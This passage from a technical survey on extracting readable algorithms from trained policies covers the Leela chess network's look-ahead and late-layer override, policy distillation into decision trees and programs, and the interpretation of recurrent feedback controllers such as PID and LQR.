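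Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests to check whether the network looked ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The patching results had the same pattern as in solved puzzles, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. They then took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move ranked first after the second-to-last layer. Cutting one link in L12H12 removed the right move from first place in 30% of these puzzles, and also cutting a similar link in another head raised this to 44%. Cutting the strongest other link in each of the two heads instead removed it in only 7.5%. Look-ahead therefore produced the right answer in a substantial share of these puzzles. The figures are lower bounds because the information can take other routes, but they don't show how many of the remaining answers came from simpler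 rules.

### What causes the override

The pattern of sacrifices giving way to quiet moves suggests that the last layers favour safety. To measure this, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features of a position, such as the safety of the king. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score on average:

Δc = Σ<sub>m</sub> π(m) × (score after move m − score before it)

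where π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Early and middle layers preferred moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly preferred moves that protect their own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

They then shifted the activations after the second-to-last layer in a direction that makes the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, none of which had been used to choose the direction or strength of the shift. On 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the network solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved, which raised its success rate from 88.6% to 92.5%. Shifts in random directions had much less effect.

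This is good evidence that caution contributes to the override, but it doesn't isolate the cause. With the same push, the network also solved 34% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the effect isn't limited to answers the network had already found. Puzzles favor bold moves, so a bolder network will solve more of them however it chooses its moves. A second experiment links the effect more closely to the last layer. When the researchers pushed the activations at layer 2 instead, about three-quarters of the improvement in the recovered puzzles still arose in the last layer. The intermediate answers had hardly changed, but the last layer lowered them less.

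The training objective does not seem to cause this failure. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles to see what the network would have learned from them. On average, the search gave 93% of its tries to the right move. The network probably never saw such positions in training, so it applied a preference that usually works but fails in these puzzles.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) traces a similar failure in a newer Leela network. In one position, White can give checkmate at once, but the network gives that move a probability of 28.8% and a more cautious pawn capture 35.8%. Switching off one feature, which detects White's own pawn on g2, raised the probability of the checkmate to 90.6%. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same effect, even though the pawn has nothing to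 do with the checkmate. This locates a cause more precisely than a general push towards boldness does, but only for that position. Lin, Jin and colleagues also found that the features behind the network's top two moves overlapped by only about 7% on average. If the network computes rival moves largely separately, it can work one out correctly and still prefer the other.

### Presence and governance

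An algorithm is present in a network if the network carries out its steps and they affect the output. It governs the network's behaviour over some range of inputs if its result determines what the network does there. Most tests for look-ahead measure presence, since they record changes in a move's log odds, which can be large even when the network still ranks another move first. The original experiments could not have shown whether look-ahead was merely present or also governed the choice of move, because they used only puzzles that Leela solved, where the move found by looking ahead was also the move it played.

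Results from other networks come closer to showing that the extracted algorithm determines what the network does. Keeping only the parts named in the readout left the modular addition network's answers intact, so it needed nothing else to produce them. In Sokoban, editing the stored plan usually changed the route. Both results concern the network's final behavior, though neither guarantees the same effect on every input.

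A readout of a policy like Leela's therefore has to include when the look-ahead runs. Cruz found that this depends on the pattern of captures and on whether checkmate is near. It can also depend on an input other than the position. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players and receives a skill rating as an input. Litman switched off each attention head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2,500. For the same move in the same position, the heads that mattered were deeper at higher ratings, by 0.5 to 0.9 layers on average for the attacks Litman studied most closely. A circuit found at one rating may therefore be incomplete at another, even with identical weights.

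The readout also has to describe what the look-ahead competes with and how the network settles the competition. A more accurate description is that Leela adds support for the move it finds by looking ahead, but a preference for safety can outweigh that support. Leaving out the preference and saying only that Leela looks ahead and plays the winning move would be wrong for every forgotten puzzle. Even the more accurate description predicts a move only if someone can calculate the strength of both the support and the preference, and Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how the network implements the preference.

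The answer also depends on whether the system includes the search. Sandmann and colleagues ran the full engine on both sets of puzzles, once as normal and once with the move probabilities taken from the second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of puzzles in which it played the right first move:

| Positions the search may examine | 1 | 8 | 128 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten puzzles, normal network | 0% | 53.7% | 92.0% | 99.1% |
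| Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer | 43.7% | 75.3% | 94.8% | 99.3% |
| Solved puzzles, normal network | 100% | 99.98% | over 99.99% | 100% |
| Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer | 76.7% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The 0% and 100% in the first column follow from how the researchers chose the puzzles. With enough search, the override almost disappears from the engine's play, although the engine has to search more to overcome it. A policy that acts without search has no such correction.

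### Whether the override is part of the algorithm

One could object that the last layer is part of Leela's algorithm and so doesn't override it. On this view, a learned algorithm is the whole procedure that turns inputs into outputs, which includes the last layer as well as the look-ahead. The supposed earlier answer is then an unfinished calculation, which Leela would use only if someone removed the last layer.

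The tournament supports this objection. The last layer raises the network's rating by about 600 points, a gap at which the stronger player should score roughly 97%. It corrects far more moves than it spoils. A program with a bug in its last step is still one program, so the objection holds even if the override is a mistake by the standard of the network's training.

The objection is right about the word "algorithm", but accepting it means that nobody has yet extracted Leela's algorithm. Researchers have found a component that looks ahead, and they know some of the conditions under which it matters. They don't yet know the rule for combining that component with the rest of the network, so appealing to the full algorithm doesn't help anyone predict a move. A readout that included the rule could be tested by forecasting, on positions not yet run through the network, when Leela would play a different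 move from the one found by looking ahead.

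## Replacing a policy with a readable program

Extracting a policy's algorithm is difficult, so many researchers instead train a readable program to imitate the network. This is called policy distillation, and the new policy is usually simpler than the original. It can be a decision tree, a formula or a few lines of code, and software can often prove things about it that would be very hard to prove about a network.

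MIPS and the method that turns transformers into RASP programs both extract a program from a network's internals. Distillation instead trains a program to imitate the network, usually using only the network's actions, so nothing links a line of the resulting program to any part of the network.

### Three ways to compare a program with a network

Return is the total reward a policy collects in a run, usually averaged over many runs. Action agreement is the share of states from ordinary runs in which the program and the network choose the same action. Agreement off the usual states is the same share measured on other states, such as those a robot reaches after someone pushes it off course.

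Suppose a network steers a robot down a corridor three squares wide. It goes forward in the middle column and turns back towards the middle from either side. When the robot starts in the middle, a program that always goes forward earns the same return as the network and has 100% action agreement with it, but their agreement in the side columns is zero.

A program can also match a policy's choices in most states and still get a low return. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example with a row of squares numbered −9 to 9. The agent starts at 0. It gets a reward of 30 for stepping down from square −8 and 29.5 for reaching square 9. The best policy walks left to −8 and steps down. A program that always goes left makes the best policy's choice in nine of the ten squares it passes through, but it never steps down, so it gets no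 reward. A program that always goes right makes that choice in only one of ten squares and gets 29.5.

### Decision trees and the cost of an error

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, that ends in an action. The simplest way to train one is to record the network's runs and fit the tree to its actions. The trouble starts with the tree's first mistake, which can lead to a state that never appears in the recording, where the tree has no example to follow. An older method called DAgger corrects for this:

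1. Run the network and record each state with the network's action.
2. Fit a tree to the record.
3. Run the tree, and add every state it reaches to the record, with the action the network would have chosen there.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then keep the best tree.

VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues introduced, also takes account of how much each error costs. Let V(s) be the return the network would earn from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the return if the agent took action a once and the network then took over. The return that a program loses compared with the network is, on average, exactly

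Σ<sub>t</sub> [V(s<sub>t</sub>) − Q(s<sub>t</sub>, a<sub>t</sub>)]

where s<sub>t</sub> and a<sub>t</sub> are the states and actions in the program's own runs. In the example, always going left costs 30 at square −8 and nothing anywhere else. Always going right costs nothing until square 8, because the agent could still turn back in time, and then costs 0.5.

Both features of VIPER follow from the formula. The sum runs over the states the program itself visits, so the training data should come from those states. The formula also weights each error by the return it loses, so VIPER samples training examples with probability proportional to V(s) minus the lowest Q(s, a), which is the return lost by taking the worst action in that state.

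On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that matched the network's perfect score, while DAgger without weights needed 7,967. However, the tree's inputs were the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, while the network's input was the screen image. A tree with three nodes could balance a pole on a moving cart. For a simulated running robot, the tree needed 9,757 nodes, which is too many to read, and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

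Bastani and colleagues also trained a 31-node tree on a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A verification program then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swings back and forth and can miss the ball. After they added one node, the program proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

Later work found limits to this approach. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that other trees of the same size can perform better than VIPER's. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that the distilled tree performs badly when no tree approximates the network well, even if a different tree could have done the task.

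### Programs that drive a car

Trees compare inputs with fixed thresholds, which is awkward for smooth control. Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, searched instead for short programs to drive a simulated racing car. They supplied a template with gaps. The template allowed if-statements that switch between PID controllers, which are standard formulas that combine the current error, the recent total error and the rate of change. The search filled the gaps so that the program's actions came close to a trained network's, and continued for as long as the program's reward improved. In plain notation, the program it found for acceleration is:

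```
target = 0.44 if the car is almost exactly on the centre line, otherwise 0.40
error  = target − engine speed
acceleration = 3.97 × error
             + 0.01 × sum of the last five errors
             + 48.79 × (previous engine speed − current engine speed)
```

If the car is on the centre line and the engine speed has stayed at 0.42, the acceleration is 0.0794 + 0.001 + 0, or about 0.08. The program uses only two of the 29 sensors.

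Like DAgger, the search kept adding states from the program's own laps. Without them, 12 hours of searching produced no program that could finish a race. The table compares the network with the finished programs, one for each training track:

| Track | Network's lap | Program's lap |
|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 (training) | 0:54 | 1:02 |
| CG Track 2 (new) | crashed after 1,608 m | 1:41 |
| E-Road (new) | crashed after 1,902 m | 1:52 |
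| Aalborg (training) | 1:50 | 2:39 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | crashed after 1,688 m | 3:17 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | crashed after 3,232 m | 3:20 |

*Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a follow-up, notes that the simulator's results vary even with a fixed random seed, but these gaps are too large for that to matter. The programs are slower than the network on familiar tracks but far more reliable on new ones. This difference also makes them poor descriptions of the network, since predictions based on them of how it would drive on a new track would have been wrong all four times.

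Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits the data, without starting from a template. Researchers have used it and related methods both to imitate a network's actions and to search directly for formulas that earn a high reward.

### State machines from recurrent policies

A program that replaces a policy with memory must also have memory. Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, converted recurrent policies into finite-state machines. They trained two small networks, one for the policy's observations and one for its hidden states, to compress each input into a short code whose entries take only three values and then reconstruct the input. They inserted these networks into the policy, so that everything it remembered had to pass through a code. This often hardly changed the policy's performance. They then treated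 each distinct hidden-state code as a state of the machine and used recorded runs to tabulate which state follows which.

This is closer to extraction than VIPER is, because the machine's states come from the network's own memory. But inserting the codes changes the network, and further training to recover lost performance changes it again. The machine therefore describes the modified network exactly but the original only approximately.

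Koul and colleagues then shrank each machine to the smallest one with the same behaviour and interpreted the result. Danesh and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, objected that shrinking can merge states with different meanings. For example, a policy might wait in one state because a door is closed and in another because a person is in the way. If both states lead to the same later actions, the smallest machine merges them and loses the network's distinction between the two. Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the full machine and simplified it in ways that preserve the policy's decision points.

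### Guarantees, readability and pruning

VIPER has to consult the network throughout training. Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025), in *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, distil a policy from a fixed set of recorded runs, with a guarantee about how much return the readable policy can lose. If J is the expected return and no reward exceeds 1, then

J<sub>readable</sub> − J<sub>expert</sub> ≥ A − γ D² / (2(1 − γ)³)

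Here A is the average of Q − V for the readable policy's actions on the expert's states, γ discounts later rewards, and D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state.

The guarantee is very weak in practice. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of D² is 495,000. If the two policies choose different actions with certainty in even one state, D is at least 1, so the formula allows a loss of 495,000 or more, although no policy could lose more than 100. The training program also measures the difference only on recorded states, while the guarantee depends on the state where the policies differ most, whether or not it was recorded.

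The formula is more useful as a guide to what to imitate. On a pendulum task where many actions have the same effect, adding the formula's first term to plain imitation raised the average return and made it more consistent. Dispoto and colleagues also distilled a trading agent into a simple rule: buy when the best price has more bids than offers, and sell when it has fewer. The rule earns much of the agent's profit before trading costs, but this doesn't establish their conclusion that the agent had learned the rule. The agent, itself a large collection of decision trees, drew heavily on most of its inputs, so it was probably doing more than comparing two of them.

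Measuring how readable such programs are with human studies is expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) proposed two substitutes in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They rewrite each policy as plain step-by-step Python. The time the program takes to choose an action stands for the effort of working out one decision by hand, and its size in bytes stands for the effort of reading the whole policy.

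They applied this to about 40,000 distilled policies. Trees did better on time, because each decision uses only one path through the tree, but small networks could do better on size. No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of readability and return for landing a spacecraft, and a tree did for Pong. In the game Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, no distilled policy reached the target score. Neither time nor size shows whether a reader would understand the policy or how faithful it is to the original network.

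Trees can also be pruned after training. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, remove the branches that a policy uses least, run the policy again, and accept the cut only if it passes what they call a non-inferiority test. In medicine, such a test must account for sampling error when checking that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. Their test only requires the average return to stay above a floor, which is risky when returns vary widely. One tree for landing a spacecraft scored 237 with 1,024 leaves (end points), 138 with 116 leaves and 206 with 32, and the standard deviation between runs was always above 90.

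Pruning rarely used branches preserves a tree's performance on its task but can make the tree a worse guide to the network, because those branches handle unusual states. Measuring return would reveal this only if such states came up during the test. A tree that earns a higher return than the network can also be a poor guide to it. In another version of the landing task, the unpruned tree scored 233 and the network it imitated scored 149, so the tree cannot have been reproducing whatever made the network fail.

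### Recovering a hidden program by experiment

All these methods depend on which states the researcher observes. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models can reconstruct a policy when they choose some of the observations themselves. It uses 75 hidden policies across five games, including poker and robot combat. In each of five rounds, a model sees the hidden policy play 20 opponents and can write up to five opponents of its own to provoke informative behaviour. The model then submits a program to reproduce the policy.

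The score uses a graded form of action agreement, so in poker, betting 90 chips when the hidden policy bets 100 is a much smaller error than folding. Rahmani and colleagues report how much of the gap between a simple starting program and the hidden policy each model closed. The twelve models closed between 34% and 72% of this gap on average, and no model recovered more than 7 of the 75 policies almost completely. Newer models would probably do better.

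Designing experiments helped only modestly, reducing the average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and from 0.16 to 0.15 for GPT-5, and making no difference on average for two other models. A model can influence the hidden policy only by playing against it, so it cannot put the policy in an arbitrary state.

The hidden policies in this benchmark are themselves programs of 29 to 443 lines, so a short, exact answer always exists. This makes the benchmark easier in one important way than distilling a network, whose behaviour may have no short description. The tests also use states from the hidden policy's own games, so even a perfect score would not show whether the recovered program matches the hidden policy in other states.

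### Policies that are readable from the start

A readable policy doesn't have to match another policy if it is the one that acts. In *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, Kresse and Lampert (2026) trained policies for simulated robots as logic circuits made of small tables that each turn six bits into one. The circuits got about as much reward as ordinary networks on four of five tasks. On the fifth, which was to make a robot run, the standard circuit scored 7,500 and the network 11,500, while a much larger circuit scored over 10,300.

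Such a circuit is exact but hard to understand. Kresse and Lampert could see which thresholds and inputs it used (about 275 of the 376 inputs for a humanoid robot), but they did not explain what its 2,000 or so tables compute together. Training a policy in a readable form removes the question of whether the program is faithful to the policy, but someone may still have to work out the algorithm.

*SD-DPC* (Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa, 2026) obtains much shorter policies. It starts with a list of candidate terms, such as x, x² and cos x, and adjusts their coefficients by simulating the controller in a closed loop with a system model learned from data. During training, it deletes terms whose coefficients become small.

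One of their tasks is to bring a Van der Pol oscillator to rest. Left alone, this system settles into a steady swing. If x is its position, v its velocity and u the controller's push, the velocity changes at the rate (1 − x²)v − x + u. Training kept three of 14 candidate terms:

u = −0.987x − 2.886v + 0.272x²v

Substituting this for u gives a rate of −1.987x − 1.886v − 0.728x²v. Now define an energy E = ½(1.987x² + v²). Its rate of change is

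1.987xv + v(−1.987x − 1.886v − 0.728x²v) = −1.886v² − 0.728x²v²

which is never positive. The energy falls whenever the system is moving. If the system stops for an instant away from x = 0, the term −1.987x sets it moving again. It therefore comes to rest at x = 0 from any starting point. The proof ignores the limit on how hard the real controller can push, and assumes that it adjusts continuously rather than ten times a second.

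Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa also trained an ordinary network for each task and distilled it onto the terms that their own method had selected. Only the coefficients differed between the two short policies. The table gives the average loss, in thousandths, over 500 test runs:

| Task | Network | Short policy trained directly | Short policy distilled from the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two water tanks | 0.144 | 0.012 | 0.209 |
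| Oscillator | 41.0 | 49.9 | 96.8 |
| Reaching a target past an obstacle | 0.298 | 4.75 | 62.6 |

On the oscillator, the distilled policy's loss was about twice that of the directly trained policy. On the obstacle task, the distilled policy entered the forbidden area in 60.8% of runs, compared with 0.2% for the directly trained policy and none for the network. Its actions differed from the network's by at most 0.08 in states the network visited, but by up to 0.35 in states the distilled policy reached itself.

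The comparison is somewhat unfair to distillation. It used the terms that worked best for the other method, and the distilled policy learned only from the network's own runs, without the correction that DAgger and VIPER make. Better data might close some of the gap. But three terms can't reproduce everything a network does, and fitting its actions does not prioritize the parts that matter most for control.

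### What a replacement proves about the original

A program that achieves the same return as the network proves that the task has a readable solution of that size. For example, a program with three nodes can balance a pole, so a network that does the same doesn't need a complicated algorithm, though it may have one. If the program also usually chooses the same actions as the network, it can predict the network's choices in states like those tested. Perfect agreement in every state would show that the two compute the same function, but they could still use different algorithms, as a lookup table and a rotation do for addition on a clock face.

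Researchers can still use the program to decide what to look for inside the network. If a decision tree for Pong relies on the ball's speed, they can use probes and activation patching to test whether the network does too.

Proofs about the program do not automatically apply to the network. The simplified Pong tree had a flaw that was absent from the network it imitated, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network had other flaws. Repairing the tree and proving that it never loses did not answer that question. The proof is useful to someone who uses the tree in place of the network.

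To transfer a proof to the network, one would have to bound how much the two policies' actions can differ in every state that matters, and show that a difference of that size is harmless. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa calculated what this would require in the obstacle task, where the proof would have to transfer from the network to its imitation. By their measure of distance from the obstacle, the network needed a margin of at least 1.05, but its actual margin was 0.06. Bounding the difference also requires analysing the network itself, which is slow. Bastani and colleagues checked how far the inputs could change before a Pong policy changed its action. For the tree, the check took under three seconds for each state they tried. For a network, it took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the five states, and had not finished after an hour for the fifth.

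## Reading controllers that act through feedback

Engineers wrote control algorithms as equations long before they trained neural networks to control machines, so researchers have some idea of what to look for in a trained controller. The algorithm may consist of a few gains, numbers that set how strongly the controller responds to an error. It may also include an estimate of something the sensors do not measure, an oscillator that times a repeated movement, or an internal model that reproduces a disturbance so that the controller can cancel it. These components can be hard to find because the controller and the machine form a closed loop, so a pattern in the controller's activity may come from the loop as a whole.

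### Control laws as algorithms

Most industrial feedback loops use a PID controller, which adds a proportional, an integral and a derivative term:

u<sub>t</sub> = K<sub>p</sub>e<sub>t</sub> + K<sub>i</sub>I<sub>t</sub> + K<sub>d</sub>(e<sub>t</sub> − e<sub>t−1</sub>)/Δ

Here u is the controller's output, e is the error (the target minus the measurement), Δ is the time between steps, and I<sub>t</sub> = I<sub>t−1</sub> + Δe<sub>t</sub> is the running total of the error. K<sub>p</sub>, K<sub>i</sub> and K<sub>d</sub> are the gains. The proportional term responds to the present error, the derivative term damps the response, and the integral term corrects persistent errors. For example, a heater has to keep running to hold a cold room at its target temperature, and the integral is then the only term that isn't zero.

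Linear-quadratic control calculates the gains from a model of the system, x<sub>t+1</sub> = Ax<sub>t</sub> + Bu<sub>t</sub>, where x lists the state, such as a position and a velocity. It minimises the total of xᵀQx + uᵀRu over all steps, where Q sets the cost of being away from the target and R sets the cost of effort. The best policy is

u<sub>t</sub> = −Kx<sub>t</sub>, with K = (R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

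where M solves the Riccati equation:

M = Q + AᵀMA − AᵀMB(R + BᵀMB)⁻¹BᵀMA

*Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments* (Ger and Barak, 2025) uses the example of a mass that slides without friction. At each step, its position changes by its velocity, and its velocity changes by the controller's push, u. If the cost is the squared position plus the squared velocity, with no penalty on the push, the optimal push is u = −0.618 × position − 1.618 × velocity. A mass that starts at rest one unit from the target is still one unit away after one step, then 0.38, 0.15 and 0.06 units away after the next three.

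This policy needs the velocity, which a sensor may not measure. A Kalman filter estimates the whole state from partial and noisy measurements:

x̂<sub>t+1</sub> = Ax̂<sub>t</sub> + Bu<sub>t</sub> + L<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub> − Cx̂<sub>t</sub>)

Here x̂ is the estimate, y is the measurement, and Cx̂ is the measurement predicted from the estimate. L sets the size of the correction and is larger when the measurements are more reliable than the predictions. Suppose the predicted position is 3, the sensor reads 5, and L is 0.5 for position and 0.2 for velocity. The correction adds 1 to the next position estimate and 0.4 to the next velocity estimate. The controller uses x̂ in place of x in the linear-quadratic policy, so reading out the algorithm would require locating both the estimate and the gains.

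### Tools for a network in a loop

The tools for finding such things in a recurrent network come largely from neuroscience. Almani, Lazzari and colleagues (2025) recount in *Embodied sensorimotor control* that individual neurons in the brain's motor areas respond to a mixture of things, so researchers struggled to say what each one computes. Many therefore began to treat the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point moving through a high-dimensional space, and to study the rules of its motion.

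The analysis of a recurrent network starts with fixed points, which are hidden states that the network's update leaves unchanged when the input is constant. Close to a fixed point, each step of the network multiplies any small deviation by a matrix whose eigenvalues determine how the deviation changes. A deviation with an eigenvalue of 0.9 shrinks by a tenth at every step, and one with 1.1 grows by a tenth. An eigenvalue of 1 preserves the deviation, so a network can use it to store a running total, and complex eigenvalues make the state rotate.

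In a closed loop, the eigenvalues that matter are those of the network and the machine together. For the sliding mass, with u = −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity, they solve

λ² − (2 − k₂)λ + (1 − k₂ + k₁) = 0

If the controller uses only the position, k₂ is zero and the eigenvalues are 1 ± i√k₁. Their magnitude is √(1 + k₁), which is above 1 for any positive k₁, so the mass swings back and forth more and more widely. This controller has no memory and nothing in it is unstable, so examining it alone would not reveal the problem.

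A limit cycle is a closed path that nearby paths approach, such as the repeated sequence of states in a steady walk. To test for one, researchers run two simulations that differ by a tiny push and average the logarithm of the factor by which the gap between them changes at each step. A negative average means the runs converge. Researchers can also ablate the feedback, setting sensor readings to zero or replacing them, to find out whether a behaviour depends on those readings.

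### What survives a change of basis

Even a perfect analysis cannot always determine what each neuron in a controller represents. A linear controller with memory has the form

h<sub>t+1</sub> = Fh<sub>t</sub> + Gy<sub>t</sub>, u<sub>t</sub> = Hh<sub>t</sub> + Dy<sub>t</sub>

where y is its input. As in the networks that MIPS simplifies, the coordinates of the hidden state can change without affecting the outputs. A controller that stores Th instead of h, for any invertible matrix T, only needs the matrices TFT⁻¹, TG, HT⁻¹ and D. Mathematicians call this a change of basis.

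A PID controller with proportional, integral and derivative gains of 3, 2 and 0.5 and a time step of 0.1 can store the integral I and the last error e, and output 2I − 5e plus 8.2 times the current error. A second controller could store a = I + e and b = I − e, and output −1.5a + 3.5b plus 8.2 times the current error. The two behave identically, but the second has no neuron that holds the integral, and neither of its weights on a and b corresponds to a single gain.

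The input-output response, which is the sequence of outputs that follows a single error of 1, is the same in every basis. Here it is 8.2, −4.8, and then 0.2 at every later step. In general it is D, HG, HFG, HF²G and so on, where every T cancels. The gains can be calculated from these outputs. The lasting 0.2 is K<sub>i</sub>Δ, so K<sub>i</sub> is 2, and the first two outputs then give K<sub>d</sub> and K<sub>p</sub>. The eigenvalues of F are also the same in every basis. It therefore makes sense to say that a linear controller integrates its error, but a claim that a particular neuron is the integrator depends on the basis.

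Most networks apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, which makes some bases more natural than others. But close to a fixed point, these networks behave almost linearly, so this reason for preferring one basis over another mostly disappears.

### Controllers that agree until something pushes them

A change of basis leaves a controller's behaviour the same on every input. In a closed loop, two controllers can also match on everything a researcher records and still compute different functions.

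Let x be the position of a mass, x′ its velocity and x″ its acceleration, and let the controller set the acceleration, so x″ = u. Compare these laws:

- **Position and velocity:** u = −x − 2x′
- **Velocity only:** u = −x′

Suppose the mass is moving towards the target at a speed equal to its distance from it, so x′ = −x. The position-and-velocity law then gives an acceleration of −x + 2x = x, and the velocity-only law also gives x. This acceleration keeps x′ equal to −x, so under either law a mass starting at x = 1 follows x = e<sup>−t</sup>. No amount of data from such runs can distinguish the laws.

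To see what happens after a push, let s = x + x′, which is zero in all these runs. The rate of change of s is x′ + u. Under the position-and-velocity law this equals −s, so s decays to zero and the mass returns to the target. Under the velocity-only law it equals 0, so s keeps whatever value the push gave it, and the mass comes to rest at x = s. The table shows the position after a push gives a mass at rest on the target a velocity of 1:

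| Time after the push | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity | 0 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Velocity only | 0 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The recorded data fit every law of the form u = −kx − (1 + k)x′. If k is negative, even the smallest push sends the mass away from the target permanently, so ordinary operating data cannot even establish that the controller is stable. Pushing the mass once, however, can distinguish between all these laws.

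A researcher with access to the policy itself has other options. If the policy is linear and has no memory, its weights are the coefficients, so the researcher can read them directly. If it has memory, its response to a state also depends on what came before, so the researcher has to disturb a complete run instead of just feeding it an unusual state.

In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) combined such disturbances with ablation. They trained recurrent policies to walk a simulated four-legged robot, shoved it sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times its weight, and fixed chosen neurons at their average value over a normal stride. A neuron that matters only for regaining balance could look idle in an undisturbed walk. The experiments revealed a quick hip movement that restores balance and identified recurrent neurons involved in the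 recovery. Under a push of three times the robot's weight, a policy trained on rough ground recovered in 21.0% of trials, while one also trained with random pushes recovered in 76.1%.

### A network with PID gains as its weights

The easiest controller to read is one whose designers made it readable. Félix-Arredondo, Astengo-Noguez and Ucan-Puc (2026), in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network*, write PID as a small recurrent network with a fixed memory of two numbers, the integral and the last error. Training changes only three output weights. If c₁ multiplies the stored integral, c₂ the last error and c₀ the current error, then

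K<sub>i</sub> = c₁, K<sub>d</sub> = −Δc₂, K<sub>p</sub> = c₀ − Δc₁ + c₂

The fixed memory removes the ambiguity about the basis. With the weights 2, −5 and 8.2 from the earlier example and Δ = 0.1, the formulas give back gains of 2, 0.5 and 3. No interpretation is necessary, but the network can't learn anything other than PID.

Félix-Arredondo and colleagues trained it without a teacher or any known gains. The loss was the average cost of a single step of the machine, starting from states drawn from a fixed distribution. They proved that training reaches the one best set of gains from any starting weights, provided that the error, its integral and its rate of change vary independently enough. Without this condition, the best gains may not be unique. For the sliding mass, many sets of gains would have the same cost if every training state satisfied x′ = −x. The proof also covers only the cost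 of a single step, and the gains that minimize it may not be best, or even stable, in the long run.

An LSTM, a common recurrent network whose gates control what it stores, cannot represent PID exactly. Each number in its hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so its output has a fixed maximum, but the integral of a constant error grows without limit. An LSTM can approximate an integral over the length of its training runs, so a readout that describes an LSTM as an integrator should include how long that description holds.

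Félix-Arredondo and colleagues also added a learned recurrent network to a carefully tuned PID controller and trained the two together. This lowered the long-run cost by 1.9 to 3.5% on three kinds of machine. The improvement is small, but the PID gains no longer describe the whole controller.

### A network that learned to use velocity

Ger and Barak studied a network of 100 recurrent neurons that was not designed to be readable. It controlled the sliding mass for 50 steps at a time and received only the mass's position. Its loss was the average squared distance of the position and velocity from zero. To follow what the network learned, they recorded its pushes, u, during training and fitted them with the formula u ≈ −k₁ × position − k₂ × velocity. They call k₁ and k₂ the effective gains.

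Training had three stages. In the first, the network learned to push against the current position. As shown above, this cannot stabilise the mass, but it helps in a short run. For example, with k₁ = 0.04, a mass that starts at the target with a velocity of 1 stays within about 13 units of it for 50 steps, while with no control it would drift 50 units away.

In the second stage, the loss barely improved until the eigenvalues of the joint system fell below 1 in magnitude and the effective gains moved into the stable region. Ger and Barak explain this plateau as a conflict between reducing the error over the next few steps and keeping the loop stable in the long run, which push the eigenvalues in nearly opposite directions. Consistent with this explanation, shorter training runs moved the eigenvalues away from stability and longer ones moved them towards it. In the last stage, the network refined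 its policy until the mass reached the target quickly without swinging.

Ger and Barak describe the second stage as building a world model. Stable control does require the network to store some information about the past, because the current position alone is not enough, but this information could be much simpler than a model of how the mass moves. The rule u<sub>t</sub> = −0.333 × current position + 0.296 × previous position brings the mass to rest and stores only one past measurement. The effective gains would not show whether the network uses this kind of rule or a Kalman filter, which predicts each new position and corrects the prediction.

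Analysing the weights gives a more exact account, but of a simplified network. Ger and Barak removed the non-linear function and restricted the recurrent weights to the form pqᵀ, where p and q are lists of 100 numbers. Trained networks had come close to this form without the restriction. The behaviour of the whole loop then depends on just four numbers, each measuring how well two of the lists of weights line up. These numbers are the same in every basis, so they describe the controller without assigning a meaning to any neuron. For the original network, the gains are fitted to its behaviour, and the formula is only approximate.

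Ger and Barak also trained an identical network to imitate a finished controller on random inputs, with no mass for it to move. Partway through training, it became much worse at controlling the mass while its imitation kept improving. It later recovered, and its control loss fell by about four orders of magnitude while its imitation loss fell by only about one. Small differences in imitation can therefore have a large effect on closed-loop control, as they did for the policy distilled into a short formula in the obstacle task.

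### Whether a rhythm belongs to the network

A repeating pattern in the hidden state is weak evidence of an oscillator, because repeating inputs can produce it. For example, a memory that halves its value and adds the input at every step ends up alternating between 4/3 and 2/3 if the input alternates between 1 and 0, but settles at a constant value if the input is constant.

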